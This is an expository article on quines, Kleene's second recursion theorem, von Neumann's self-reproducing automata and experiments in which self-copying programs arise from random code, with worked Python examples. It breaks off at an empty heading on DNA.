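# Quines, Kleene's Recursion Theorem and Programs That Access Their Own Code

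## Programs as data and the worry about regress

A computer program has self-access when it can compute its own complete source code from within and use that code as data. The source code is the finite text that fully specifies the program. The simplest example is a quine, which takes no input and outputs exactly its own source code. The general result is the second recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Cole Kleene proved in 1938. For any computable procedure that takes a code and an input, the theorem guarantees a program that behaves, on every input, like that procedure when it is given the program's own code. Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, calls the theorem a "little gem" and notes that Kleene fitted its statement and proof into the last two lines of a section of a short paper. The theorem belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematical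 logic that studies which functions a mechanical procedure can compute. It is closely related to John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and to the sentences Kurt Gödel used to prove arithmetic incomplete. It is also relevant to what a software agent can work out from its own code, and to neural networks that output or change their own weights.

There is a simple argument that a program cannot access its own code. A text that contains a complete copy of itself must also contain the copy's copy, and so on, which is impossible for a finite text.

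### A map that contains itself

The philosopher Josiah Royce (1855–1916) gave this argument its best-known form in "The One, the Many, and the Infinite", a supplementary essay to his Gifford Lectures. Suppose somebody levels a patch of ground in England and draws on it a map of England, exact down to the smallest marking. The map is then one of the markings on the surface of England, so it must contain a map of itself, which must contain another, "and so on without limit". An observer who found a last map in the series, with no further map inside it, would know that the map-maker had failed. Peters (2008), in *Resemblance Made Absolutely Exact*, recounts that Jorge Luis Borges put Royce's map beside Zeno's paradox in a poem listing his favourite things, and most people who know the map know it through Borges.

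Royce concluded that such a map, if it existed, would have infinitely many parts, and he did not take the endless series as a refutation. He connected the map with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite system as one whose elements can be matched one to one with the elements of a proper part of it.

That last sentence is a problem for programs, because they are finite. If a program of 1,000 characters stores its own text, character for character, between quotation marks, the copy uses up all 1,000 characters and leaves no room for the quotation marks or for the instruction that does something with the copy. Adding them makes the program $k$ characters longer, so the copy is out of date, and updating the copy makes the program longer again. For a program of length $n$ to contain a full copy of itself in this way, $n$ would have to equal $n + k$ with $k$ greater than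 zero, which is impossible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) describes another version of the worry, which is about order. Computability theory identifies a program by a number. To write a program that outputs its own number, the programmer would seemingly need to know that number before the program exists.

### Programs as texts, and texts as numbers

The practice of giving programs numbers goes back to Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*. A Turing machine has a finite list of internal states and moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each instruction has the same five parts: the current state, the symbol on the square, the symbol to print in its place, the direction to move, and the next state. Turing wrote state number $i$ as the letter D followed by $i$ letters A, and symbol number $j$ as D followed by $j$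 letters C. The instruction "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2" then becomes the string

DADDCRDAA;

He next replaced each letter by a digit (A by 1, C by 2, D by 3, R by 5, the semicolon by 7), which turns this instruction into 3133253117. One machine with four instructions becomes a 47-digit number. Anyone who has the number can recover the instructions.

Computability theory calls such a number an index. With a fixed encoding, one can list all programs that take one input in the order of their indices and write the functions they compute as

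$$\varphi_0, \varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$$

so that $\varphi_i(x)$ is the output of program number $i$ on input $x$. Every function that appears in the list appears infinitely often. A programmer can pad any program with steps that add 5 and then subtract 5, or add 6 and then subtract 6, and each padded text has a new index while the input-output behaviour stays the same. Turing made the same observation when he added irrelevant lines to a machine's table. An index therefore identifies a text, and two different texts may compute one function. Much of what follows depends on keeping those apart.

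### Using a text and mentioning it

Once a program is a string, it can be both run and given to other programs as input. Philosophers of language call this kind of contrast the distinction between use and mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example of "Jim went to Paris", which uses the word *Jim* to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the word to talk about the word itself. According to the entry, nobody has found an uncontroversial way to draw the line exactly. The rough distinction is enough for programs, because the grammar of a programming language determines which characters are inside quotation marks.

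In Python, the line `print(2 + 3)` outputs 5, while `print("2 + 3")` outputs the characters 2 + 3. The first line uses the expression, so the computer runs it, while the second only mentions it as data. Python's `eval` function runs such data as code, so `eval("2 + 3")` gives 5.

The regress argument looks so strong because of how quotation works. A quotation contains the expression it quotes plus at least the quotation marks, so it is always longer than that expression, and no text can contain a quotation of the whole of itself. But quotation is only one way to mention a text. The same encyclopedia entry has the true sentence "The first seven words in this sentence contain thirty-two letters", which picks out seven of its own words by description, without quoting them.

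### Runs that never end

Some programs never stop on some inputs. For example, a program might take a number $x$ and search for a number whose square is $x$, trying 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. On input 9 it stops at 3. On input 10 it tries numbers forever, because its instructions set no upper limit on the search.

The function that this program computes has a value at 9 but not at 10. A function that may lack a value for some inputs is called partial, and one that has a value for every input is called total. Logicians allow for missing values in equations between programs by writing $f(x) \simeq g(x)$, which means that either both sides have the same value or neither side has one. Two programs that both run forever on some input therefore count as agreeing there.

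It would be convenient to allow only programs that always stop. The price of doing so becomes clear with the next idea.

### The universal machine

If a program is a string that another program can read, then a single program can do the work of all the others. Turing built one in 1936. A universal machine, or interpreter, takes another program's code and an input, and does what that program would do on that input. In symbols, there is a program $u$ such that for every index $i$ and input $x$

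$$u(i, x) \simeq \varphi_i(x).$$

Turing got there through an intermediate step. He first imagined a machine that prints a running log of some other machine's activity, and that has the other machine's rules written somewhere inside it, so that it can consult them at every step. Then he observed that the rules could be taken out and replaced by different ones. In the finished design the tape has two regions. One holds the rules as a string of letters, and the other holds the log, in which each entry records the whole tape, the machine's position on it and its current state. At each step the universal machine

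1. finds the latest entry in the log,
2. compares the state and symbol recorded there with the opening of each rule until it finds a match,
3. copies out the entry again with the change that the matching rule prescribes.

Then the machine starts over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* stresses that the machine treats the rules and the log alike, as sequences of letters to copy, mark, erase and compare.

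The universal machine is fixed and finite, but it can run programs far longer than itself because they are stored on the tape, not in its rules. It can also run itself if a user writes its description on the tape. A program can therefore receive its own text from outside without difficulty, and the worry about regress applies only to a program that must produce the text itself.

The existence of an interpreter explains why partial functions are unavoidable. Suppose that in some programming language every program stops on every input, and that the language has an interpreter $u$ written in the language itself. Then a programmer can write the program $d(x) = u(x, x) + 1$, which runs program number $x$ on the input $x$ and adds 1. This program has an index too, say $j$. Running it on $j$ gives

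$$d(j) = u(j, j) + 1 = d(j) + 1,$$

which no number satisfies. A language can guarantee that all its programs stop, or it can contain its own interpreter, but it cannot do both. If programs may run forever the contradiction disappears: $d(j)$ simply has no value.

A variation on the argument shows that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop on that input. If there were such a test, one could write a program $g$ that, on input $x$, applies the test to program $x$ running on $x$, stops if the answer is "runs forever", and loops forever if the answer is "stops". Let $j$ be the index of $g$. Then $g$ stops on $j$ exactly when it does not stop on $j$, so the test cannot exist.

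In Turing's own version, a machine comes across its own number. He supposed a test for whether a machine would keep printing figures forever, and used it to design a machine that goes through the whole numbers in turn, looking for those that describe machines that pass. When it finds the tenth, for example, it computes the first ten figures that machine prints and writes down the tenth. Eventually it reaches its own number. It then has to compute the figure it is about to write, so it gets stuck, although it was designed never to. Turing concluded that the test could not exist. The machine needs no copy of itself inside its rules, because it reaches its own number by counting.

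### The s-m-n theorem

The remaining tool is a modest one. It turns a program with two inputs into a program with one, by building the other input into the text. Here is a program that adds two numbers:

```
read x, y
write x + y
```

To fix the first input at 3, strike `x` from the list of inputs and add a line that sets it:

```
read y
x := 3
write x + y
```

The new program takes one number and adds 3 to it. The edit is purely mechanical, and a program can carry it out on any other program's text. This is the content of the s-m-n theorem, which Kleene also proved in 1938. There is a computable function $s$ that takes an index $i$ and a value $x$ and returns the index of a new program, such that for every $y$

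$$\varphi_{s(i,x)}(y) \simeq \varphi_i(x, y).$$

The program on the right takes two inputs, and the edited program on the left takes one. The name comes from the general form, in which the edit fixes $m$ inputs and leaves $n$ open.

The function $s$ rewrites a program's text without running it, so $s$ stops even if the program would run forever on the values concerned. The $\simeq$ sign means that the edited program then runs forever too.

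Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, calls the program that performs this edit a program specialiser and writes one out in full for a very small language with assignments but no tests or loops. The specialiser separates the given program into its input list, body and output variable, puts a new assignment in front of the body and reassembles the pieces. This takes a constant number of steps however long the program is, because the language has no loops and copying a piece of text there means pointing to it, which takes one step.

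In Jones's version, the specialiser inserts the value as a quotation. If the value is the text of a program, the edited program has that text available as data, without running it. The value can even be the text of the program that the specialiser is editing, in which case the result contains a quotation of its own unedited version.

### Where the regress argument goes wrong

A program can have its whole text available without storing all of it, because it can compute a text much longer than the one it stores. The 18 characters of `print("ab" * 1000)`, for example, output a text of 2,000. The argument depends on the assumption that the whole text must be stored, as Royce's map has to show every marking on the ground at once. But a program can store part of itself, together with instructions for rebuilding the whole from that part. This is consistent with Dedekind's theorem, since nothing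 matches the program with a part of itself; the full copy appears in memory or in the output only when the program runs. The Python line shows only that a text can yield something longer than itself, and producing exactly the program's own text takes more care. Jones gives a program whose opening instructions, with no loops or outside help, assign the text of the entire program to a variable. Quines print their own text, and the recursion theorem covers any computable use of a program's text. The s-m-n theorem also removes the worry about order, because it lets a programmer write instructions for an index that is still a variable and supply its value in a later edit.

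## How a quine prints its own source code

The most direct way to write a quine in Python is to put the program's text between quotation marks and print it. This never quite works. The program `print('x')` outputs the letter x, and a program that outputs the text of `print('x')` is

```
print("print('x')")
```

To output the text of this new program, one needs another:

```
print('print("print(\'x\')")')
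```

Each program outputs the one before it, and none outputs itself. Their lengths are 10, 19 and 30 characters, and the next has 43. The steps get bigger because a quotation mark inside a string may need a backslash before it, called escaping, so that Python doesn't take it for the end of the string. At the next step, the backslashes need escaping too. This is the same regress as before. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) notes that a program of the form "print Q" is always longer than Q.

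### Using the data twice

A better attempt stores some text in a variable first.

```
s = 'print(s)'
print(s)
```

This program has a data part, the string in `s`, and an instruction part, the line `print(s)`. It outputs `print(s)`, so it reproduces the instruction part but not the line that stores the data. Adding a second string to describe that line would require a third to describe the line that stores the second, and so on.

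But the missing line is just `s =` followed by a quotation of the string that `s` already holds, and quoting a string is a mechanical job. Python has a function for it, `repr`, which takes a string and returns the text that a programmer would type to get that string, with quotation marks and backslashes in place. With `repr` the quine is easy to finish:

```
s = 'print("s =", repr(s))\nprint(s)'
print("s =", repr(s))
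print(s)
```

The data part is now the text of both instruction lines, with `\n` standing for the line break between them. `print("s =", repr(s))` outputs `s =` and the quoted data, which is the first line of the program. Then `print(s)` outputs the same data without quotation marks, which is the remaining two lines.

The program stores all of its code in a string except the line that defines the string. It uses the string twice, once quoted to rebuild that line and once unquoted to reproduce the rest of the code.

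### The run, character by character

The university course notes *Recursion Theorem* give a shorter quine, which handles both uses in one step:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

In Python, the `%` operator between a string and a value fills in the placeholders in the string. It replaces `%r` with the value as `repr` would quote it and `%%` with a single percent sign. In `s % s`, the string `s` is both the template and the value.

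The top line has 21 typed characters between the quotation marks, but the string in memory has only 20 because Python reads `\n` as one line break. The program then runs as follows.

| Part of the template | Characters | What Python writes | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | 4 | `s = ` | 4 |
| `%r` | 2 | `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'` | 23 |
| line break | 1 | line break | 1 |
| `print(s ` | 8 | `print(s ` | 8 |
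| `%%` | 2 | `%` | 1 |
| ` s)` | 3 | ` s)` | 3 |
| whole template | 20 | whole program | 40 |

The output matches the source exactly because of two details. First, `%r` inserts the string as it is written in the source, with its quotation marks and with the line break as `\n`. The placeholder `%s` would drop the quotation marks and print an actual line break. Second, Python does not process the inserted text again, so the `%%` inside it stays `%%`, as in the top line, while the `%%` in the template becomes a single `%`, as in the `print` line.

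(The `print` function adds a line break at the end, so the source file must end with one too.)

A quine's output must match its source exactly. If the top line uses double quotation marks instead of single ones, the program still runs, but `repr` uses single marks by default, so the output differs from the source in two characters. The altered program is not a quine, although its output is.

### The same trick in words

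The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) built a sentence in this way:

> "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

The words inside the quotation marks are the data, and the same words outside them are the instructions. To find out what the sentence is about, a reader has to write out the quoted phrase with its own quotation in front. The result is the original sentence. The sentence therefore amounts to a claim that it is false, although it does not contain the words "this sentence".

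It is a paradox, since it is false if it is true and true if it is false. The word "falsehood" causes the paradox. The same construction with a harmless predicate can give an ordinary truth: "has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation" has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation. This is true because the phrase has eight words and appears twice.

Quotation marks are convenient for writing a quine but not necessary. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss builds a quine in a tiny language that has none. Its programs use only the symbols 1 and #, and its instructions can add a symbol to the end of a storage register, jump forwards or backwards, or branch on the first symbol in a register. To mention a text, a program has to write it out symbol by symbol. Moss defines a program called *diag* that takes a text and returns the instructions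 for writing that text, followed by the text itself. Applying *diag* to its own text produces the quine.

The quine has two parts. The first writes the text of *diag* into a register, and the second is *diag*, which takes that text as input. It then outputs the instructions for writing *diag*, followed by *diag*, which is the complete program. Moss renders *diag* in English as "write the instructions to write what you see before it".

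### Doing something else with the text

A program that can print its text can also keep the text and use it. A quine with such an extra task carries what programmers call a payload. The following program computes its own source code, stores it in `t` and counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

The program outputs 63, which is its own length without the final line break. The variable `t` contains the program's complete text, including the line that computes `t`. The program can access its own code, but it is not a quine because it outputs a number.

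One can swap the last instruction for another, as long as one changes it in the data too. With

```
import hashlib; print(hashlib.sha256(t.encode()).hexdigest())
```

the program prints its own SHA-256 hash, a 64-digit fingerprint of its text. That may look impossible, because writing the hash into the program would alter the program and therefore the hash. But the program doesn't store the hash anywhere. It rebuilds its text and computes the hash from that. Making a file that displays its own hash as fixed text is a much harder job, since somebody has to search for filler bytes that make the hash come out right.

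Tychonievich (2012) writes the general pattern as a quine that ends with `doSomethingWith( thisProgram )` instead of a print instruction. His example is a program that uses its idle time to generate random programs, looking for the fastest possible version of itself. Getting its own text is the easy part, but the program would also have to check that a candidate does the same work as itself, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Moss sets a simpler exercise, which is to write a program that outputs 1 if its input is the program's own text and outputs nothing otherwise.

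### How long a quine has to be

The payload `print(len(t))` has 13 characters, but it makes the program 29 characters longer because it appears in both the instructions and the data. Each copy also needs a line break, which takes one character in the instructions and two (`\n`) in the data. A payload of $k$ characters therefore adds a little over $2k$ characters.

How much a piece of payload lengthens a quine depends on how the language quotes text. Moss's language needs two symbols to write a 1 and three to write a #. The quine contains both the payload and the instructions for writing it, so each piece of payload adds between three and four times its own length. Moss's *diag* has 176 symbols and the instructions for writing it have 426, so the quine has 602.

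Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat the doubling as inherent in self-reference. They argue that a new function must always appear in both the description and the working part, and that this makes such systems fragile. That is right for the standard construction. It doesn't hold in a language that can run a string as a program, as this Python line shows:

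```
exec(s:='t="exec(s:=%r)"%s;print(len(t))')
```

The function `exec` runs a string as Python code, and `:=` first stores that string in `s`. The program outputs 42, its own length, and contains the payload only once. Python still uses the string twice, as text to quote and as code to run, but the source code no longer needs a separate copy for each use.

Compression can also shorten a quine. The data part only has to determine the instructions, so it can be compressed if the instructions include a step that unpacks it. Suppose a payload of 10,000 characters compresses to 3,000. A standard quine needs about 20,000 characters for it, and a quine with compressed data needs about 13,000, plus the unpacking code. A quine that unpacks its data and runs it directly needs only the 3,000 and a fixed overhead. The overhead is small in Python, which comes with a decompression library. In a language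 without one, the program also has to contain and reproduce the decompressor. Compression doesn't shorten a payload without any pattern, such as a table of random digits.

The data part also determines what later copies look like. Suppose someone adds a comment, which Python ignores, to the end of the line `print(s % s)` in the two-line quine. The data string still describes the line without the comment, so the program prints the original source and the comment is lost. If they add the comment to the end of the data string instead, the output has it in both places and is again a quine. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a change in the description alone carries over into the working part of the next copy.

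### Near misses

Some programs output their own text without doing any of this. In some systems, an empty file is a valid program that outputs nothing, so its output matches its source. According to *Quines*, an entry based on this principle won at the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, and the contest rules now forbid empty programs.

A program can also read its own file. In Python, `print(open(__file__).read())` does this, since `__file__` holds the name of the file that Python started from. This prints the file's current contents, so if somebody has edited the file since the program started, the output is not the text of the running program. Reading the file is a sensible way to get source code for everyday purposes, but it only works because the operating system has kept a copy. *Quine Programs* rules it out for that reason, along with any built-in feature for printing a program's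 own representation. In BASIC, for example, the one-line program `10 LIST` prints itself because `LIST` displays the current program.

There are borderline cases. In JavaScript, a function inserted into a string turns into its own source text, which makes a 21-character program possible:

```
($=_=>`($=${$})()`)()
```

Programmers have called it the shortest proper quine in a major language. It would fail under the strict rule, because the language supplies the text.

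A language designer can make writing a quine trivial. Bratley and Millo (1972), in *Self-Reproducing Programs*, define a language, L, in which any string of characters is a program that prints itself. They conclude that the problem is interesting only for widely known, standardised languages.

### Programs that return after several steps

A program may output a different program, which outputs the original again. This needs only a small change to the template:

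```
s = 's = %r\nn = %d\nprint(s %% (s, 1 - n))'
n = 0
print(s % (s, 1 - n))
```

The placeholder `%d` takes a number. When `n = 0`, the program outputs the same text with `n = 1`, and that program outputs the original. Programmers call this a cyclic quine. If `n + 1` replaces `1 - n` in both the data and the instructions, each program outputs a copy with a higher `n`, so the sequence never returns to the first program. Manfred von Thun calls a program reproducing if its output is another reproducing program, and self-reproducing only if the output is identical to it. Some programs in his survey contain a counter that decreases until the copying stops.

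The programs in a cycle can be written in different languages, and one such cycle goes through 128. Only one program needs the self-referential step of using its data twice. The others can be plain print instructions that output the next program's text, and most of the work is in escaping that text.

### Who found it

As Jones remarks, Kleene's proof of the second recursion theorem is in essence a self-reproducing program, written before the first computer existed, and programmers have rediscovered it many times since. The history *From Idea to Reality* recounts that by 1948 John von Neumann had also planned a machine that would use one tape twice to build a copy of itself.

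In 1963 C. Y. Lee published "A Turing Machine which Prints its own Code Script". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on machines that copy themselves, summarises the idea, which it credits to Lee and to Thatcher. A built-in part of the machine outputs a description of everything except that part. Lee and Thatcher made the part so simple that the machine can compute the missing description from the partial one. In the Python quines, `repr` does this by computing, from a string, the source text that stores it. The philosopher R. J. Nelson, who adapted the idea for cognitive science, credited Lee and von Neumann and traced it back to Gödel's work of 1931.

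Bratley and Millo brought the puzzle to working programmers. After seeing a self-reproducing program that Hamish Dewar of Edinburgh University wrote in the language IMP, they looked for others. Their rules required a program to produce an exact copy of itself without reading data files or depending on how a particular computer represents characters. They published programs in SNOBOL, LISP, FORTRAN and ALGOL 60, and ran all but the ALGOL one on the University of Montreal's computer. The SNOBOL program punched an exact copy of the card deck that held its source. The FORTRAN program keeps 64 short pieces of text in a table and writes the table out twice, once in the notation for data and once as plain lines.

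A strict judge today would reject the LISP program because it looks up its own definition with a built-in function. In ALGOL, Bratley and Millo found no way to print a single closing quotation mark with their own system's output procedures, so they had to assume another set of procedures. A language must be able to output every character of its own programs before anyone can write a quine in it. Bratley and Millo also reported that colleagues were by then looking for self-reproducing programs for practically every compiler on their system.

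Douglas Hofstadter later coined the name *quine* in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in honour of W. V. Quine's work on indirect self-reference. According to the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, searching for the shortest quine in a given language is a common amusement. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, used a self-reproducing C program to explain how a compiler could pass a hidden back door on to every later version of itself. *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019) reprints part of that program.

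## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata

Organisms produce organisms as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become much more complicated. Yet everyday experience suggests that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. It also seems that an automaton, meaning a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules, must be more complicated than any automaton it builds, because it needs both a complete description of the product and the means to build it.

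Von Neumann remarked in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) that each of these conclusions seems obvious while one is thinking about the right examples. The book contains his lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and a longer manuscript from 1952 and 1953. He finished neither for publication, and Arthur Burks, a logician who had worked with him on early computers, edited and completed them after his death. Von Neumann hoped to resolve the puzzle by describing, on paper, a machine that builds a machine equal to itself.

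### Loose parts and a tape

Von Neumann imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann lecture in June 1948. Four handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a welding device, a cutting device, and a muscle that shrinks to zero length when it receives a signal. The machine identifies a part by testing it. For instance, a girder does not pass on a signal, and a muscle contracts.

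The choice of parts determines how much the exercise can explain. If the parts could do what whole organisms do, there would be no problem left to solve. If they were atoms, the designer would first have to settle questions of physics. Von Neumann conceded that taking his parts as given left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

The machine's instructions are on a tape, which is itself a chain of girders. An extra girder sticking out at a joint means 1, and its absence means 0. Von Neumann wrote $\phi(X)$ for the tape that describes, step by step, how to build a machine $X$.

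### One full cycle

The machine has three components:

- The constructor $A$ takes a tape $\phi(X)$ and builds $X$ from loose parts, using up the tape as it works.
- The copier $B$ takes any tape and turns it into two identical tapes.
- The controller $C$ switches on $B$ and then $A$, joins a tape to a machine and cuts the result loose.

Since $X$ can be any machine, it can be $A+B+C$. Suppose $A+B+C$ starts with the tape that describes $A+B+C$.

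| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | $(A+B+C)$ with $\phi(A+B+C)$ |
| $B$ copies the tape | $(A+B+C)$ with two tapes $\phi(A+B+C)$ |
| $A$ builds a machine from one of the tapes | two machines $(A+B+C)$ and one tape |
| $C$ joins the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it | $(A+B+C)$, and separately $(A+B+C)$ with $\phi(A+B+C)$ |

The offspring is an exact copy of what the parent was at the start, including the tape. The parent no longer has a tape, so it can't reproduce again. Burks pointed out that if $B$ makes three copies, one of them can stay with the parent.

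Von Neumann anticipated the objection that this is circular. He had defined $A$ and $B$ without mentioning any particular $X$, and $C$ to work with any $X$. An engineer could therefore finish $A+B+C$ first and write its description afterwards, without having to change the machine.

### Why the tape needs two uses

The constructor follows the tape as instructions for assembling girders and muscles. The copier duplicates the tape's 1s and 0s without interpreting them, so it would copy a meaningless tape just as accurately.

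Without the copier, the constructor would still build a new machine, but it would use up the only tape, so neither parent nor offspring could build anything more. The copier alone would multiply the tapes without producing a new machine to read them.

The constructor cannot build the new tape as one more object, because the tape would then have to describe itself. In von Neumann's later manuscript, the machine sits on a grid of squares. If it fits into a rectangle of $\alpha$ by $\beta$ squares, its tape lists the required state of every square, separated by commas, along with a few numbers for size and position. That takes at least $2\alpha\beta + 12$ squares, more than twice the area of the machine. A tape that also listed its own squares in this way would have to be longer than itself, which is Royce's problem again.

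The copier avoids the regress because duplicating a tape doesn't require a description of the tape. A copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann identified this as the step that overcomes the apparent rule that a builder must be larger than what it builds. A quine does the same thing when it prints its string once with quotation marks and once without.

Von Neumann gave two reasons for having a machine reproduce from a description on a tape instead of by inspecting itself. The first, from 1949, was practical. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the inspector has already examined. Later he gave a deeper reason. The inspector has to stimulate a part to find out its state, and a working machine would react and change during the inspection. A tape is passive, so it stays the same while the copier reads it.

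Von Neumann also thought, but didn't prove, that copying a machine without a description would probably lead to contradictions like Richard's paradox, in which one lists all the phrases that define functions and then uses a phrase to define a function that differs from every function on the list. In the 1970s Richard Laing designed automata that reproduce by inspecting themselves, so self-inspection can work in at least some cases.

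### Inherited changes

Because a machine that only copied itself would be of limited interest, von Neumann added a further part $D$, which can be any automaton. A machine $A+B+C$ with the tape $\phi(A+B+C+D)$ builds $A+B+C+D$ and gives it a copy of the same tape. The new machine is more complicated than its parent, although the parent's tape already described $D$. All later generations also have $D$.

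Suppose a random accident changes one element of a machine with $D$. If the change is in $A$, $B$ or $C$, reproduction usually fails. If it is in $D$, the offspring don't inherit it, because the constructor works from the unchanged tape. If it is in the tape's description of $A$, $B$ or $C$, the next generation is usually sterile. If it is in the tape's description of $D$, the constructor builds a modified part $D'$ and the copier passes on the modified tape, so every later generation has $D'$.

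By any naive definition, a growing crystal reproduces itself. To exclude such cases, von Neumann suggested that real self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations.

### The critical size of complication

Von Neumann concluded that "complication is degenerative below a certain minimum level". Below that level, an automaton can only build simpler ones. Above it, an automaton can build others that are as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become explosive.

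Von Neumann described complication as "the potentiality to do things" but did not define it. By this description, it depends on how difficult an object's operations are, not how intricate the object looks. He admitted that nobody knew how to measure it, and compared this with physics, where people had to study simple systems for a long time before they could define energy and entropy. As a crude substitute, he counted parts, and guessed that with parts like his the minimum was in the millions.

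The guess is hard to test because the number depends on how much each part can do. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton, and argue that language models face a similar threshold for improving themselves. Von Neumann also left open whether machines could evolve towards greater efficiency, because he thought efficiency needed a clearer definition.

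### Twenty-nine states per cell

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the floating parts with something easier to reason about. The result was a cellular automaton, an unlimited grid of square cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours. In some states a cell passes on pulses in one direction, so a row of such cells acts as a wire. Cells in other states combine or split pulses, and one state is blank. The constructor extends an arm of cells into a blank region and sets the cells there one by one.

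The offspring has to be inactive during construction, or its finished parts would interfere with the work. The constructor therefore uses only ten inactive states and sends the completed machine a single pulse to start it. Because it can build only machines that begin inactive, a constructor that is to reproduce itself must also be able to start from an entirely inactive state. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* describes a problem in von Neumann's unfinished design, where two signals in the unit that reads and writes the tape could interfere with each other. Burks found a simple repair, but it made the unit 337 cells wide and 547 cells high, with most of the added area blank. In his second solution, the signals cross through a special circuit. This circuit needs active cells, so he had to add devices that switch it on after the starting pulse.

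Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first working implementation of von Neumann's automaton in 1994, adding three states to his 29 to simplify the design. Their constructor has about 6,300 cells and its tape about 145,000, and one reproduction takes roughly 63 billion steps. In 1968, Edgar Codd had designed a machine with only eight states per cell, but the simpler cells made the machine much larger. Tim Hutton corrected and completed Codd's design in 2010. The machine had more than 45 million non-blank cells and a tape of 208 million, and Hutton estimated that it would need at least $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ steps to copy itself.

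### Langton's loops

Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine of a very large class, an ability that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes as being "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone. In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped the requirement that a replicator have this ability and found a much smaller one, a loop of 86 cells, each with eight possible states, that copies itself in 151 steps.

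A short sequence of signals circulates inside the loop. Where an arm leaves the loop, each signal splits in two. One copy continues around the loop, and the other travels down the arm and, at its tip, makes the arm grow or turn left. Four rounds of the same signals produce the four sides of a new loop, which then separates with its own set of signals. The sequence is both copied and interpreted, as in von Neumann's scheme, but without a separate constructor or copier. However, Langton had to choose the rules of the grid to suit the loop, so the environment carries out part of the reproduction. The loop also has no room for an extra part $D$.

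### Copying programs that nobody wrote

Von Neumann and Langton designed their replicators by hand. The first programs in Tierra and Avida, two systems in which self-copying programs evolve on a computer, were also written by hand. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked in *Computational Life* whether such programs could arise from random code.

The experiment began with a "soup" of $2^{17}$ (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their language had ten instructions, two of which copy a byte. In each round the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single 128-byte program, and split it again. Instructions and data shared the same memory, so the programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The experimenters did not set a goal for the programs or reward any of them.

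In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Random programs that could copy themselves from the start do not fully explain this, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the experimenters planted one working replicator by hand. Random mutation was not necessary either, as about half of the runs ended in a takeover in a version with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. The experimenters concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

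*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Computational Life*, revises that conclusion. The earlier experiments detected replicators only after they had spread. Knierim and colleagues wrote a test that runs a single program through five generations with random partners and checks how many of its bytes survive. They could then compare the soup with generating random programs until one passes.

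| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Soup with interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 made more common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. The faster methods depend on knowing which bytes are useful. The soup starts without that information, so the comparison slightly favors those methods. Still, it shows that interaction isn't an especially good way to find replicators. Interaction is necessary for them to spread, because a program can't copy itself onto another program it never meets.

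Replicators did not arise from random code in every language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts and then possibly jumps. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it had 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. Replicators planted in these soups often took over, but none arose on their own after billions of executions. In a version of the language Forth, by contrast, a single byte can copy itself into a neighbouring program. This is close to von Neumann's crystal, although copiers of whole programs soon developed from it.

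Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave programs a task besides copying themselves. They used $2^{19}$ (524,288) random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor, and divided them into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to compute. Programs that computed their polynomial correctly were more likely to interact with others, but they still had to copy themselves.

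The first successful replicators copied two bytes at a time with a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell because no space was left for other code. Replicators that used a single block-copy instruction later took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, so the rest could evolve to solve tasks. In von Neumann's terms, they had room for a $D$. The change also happened without tasks, though more slowly, because the compact replicators survived mutations better.

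These programs have no separate tape. The processor runs their bytes as instructions, and the instructions copy the same bytes as data. Reading a byte in memory does not disturb it, so von Neumann's objection to inspecting a live machine does not apply. The programs are much smaller than his automaton partly because the processor supplies the interpreter and the copying instruction.

### The comparison with DNA

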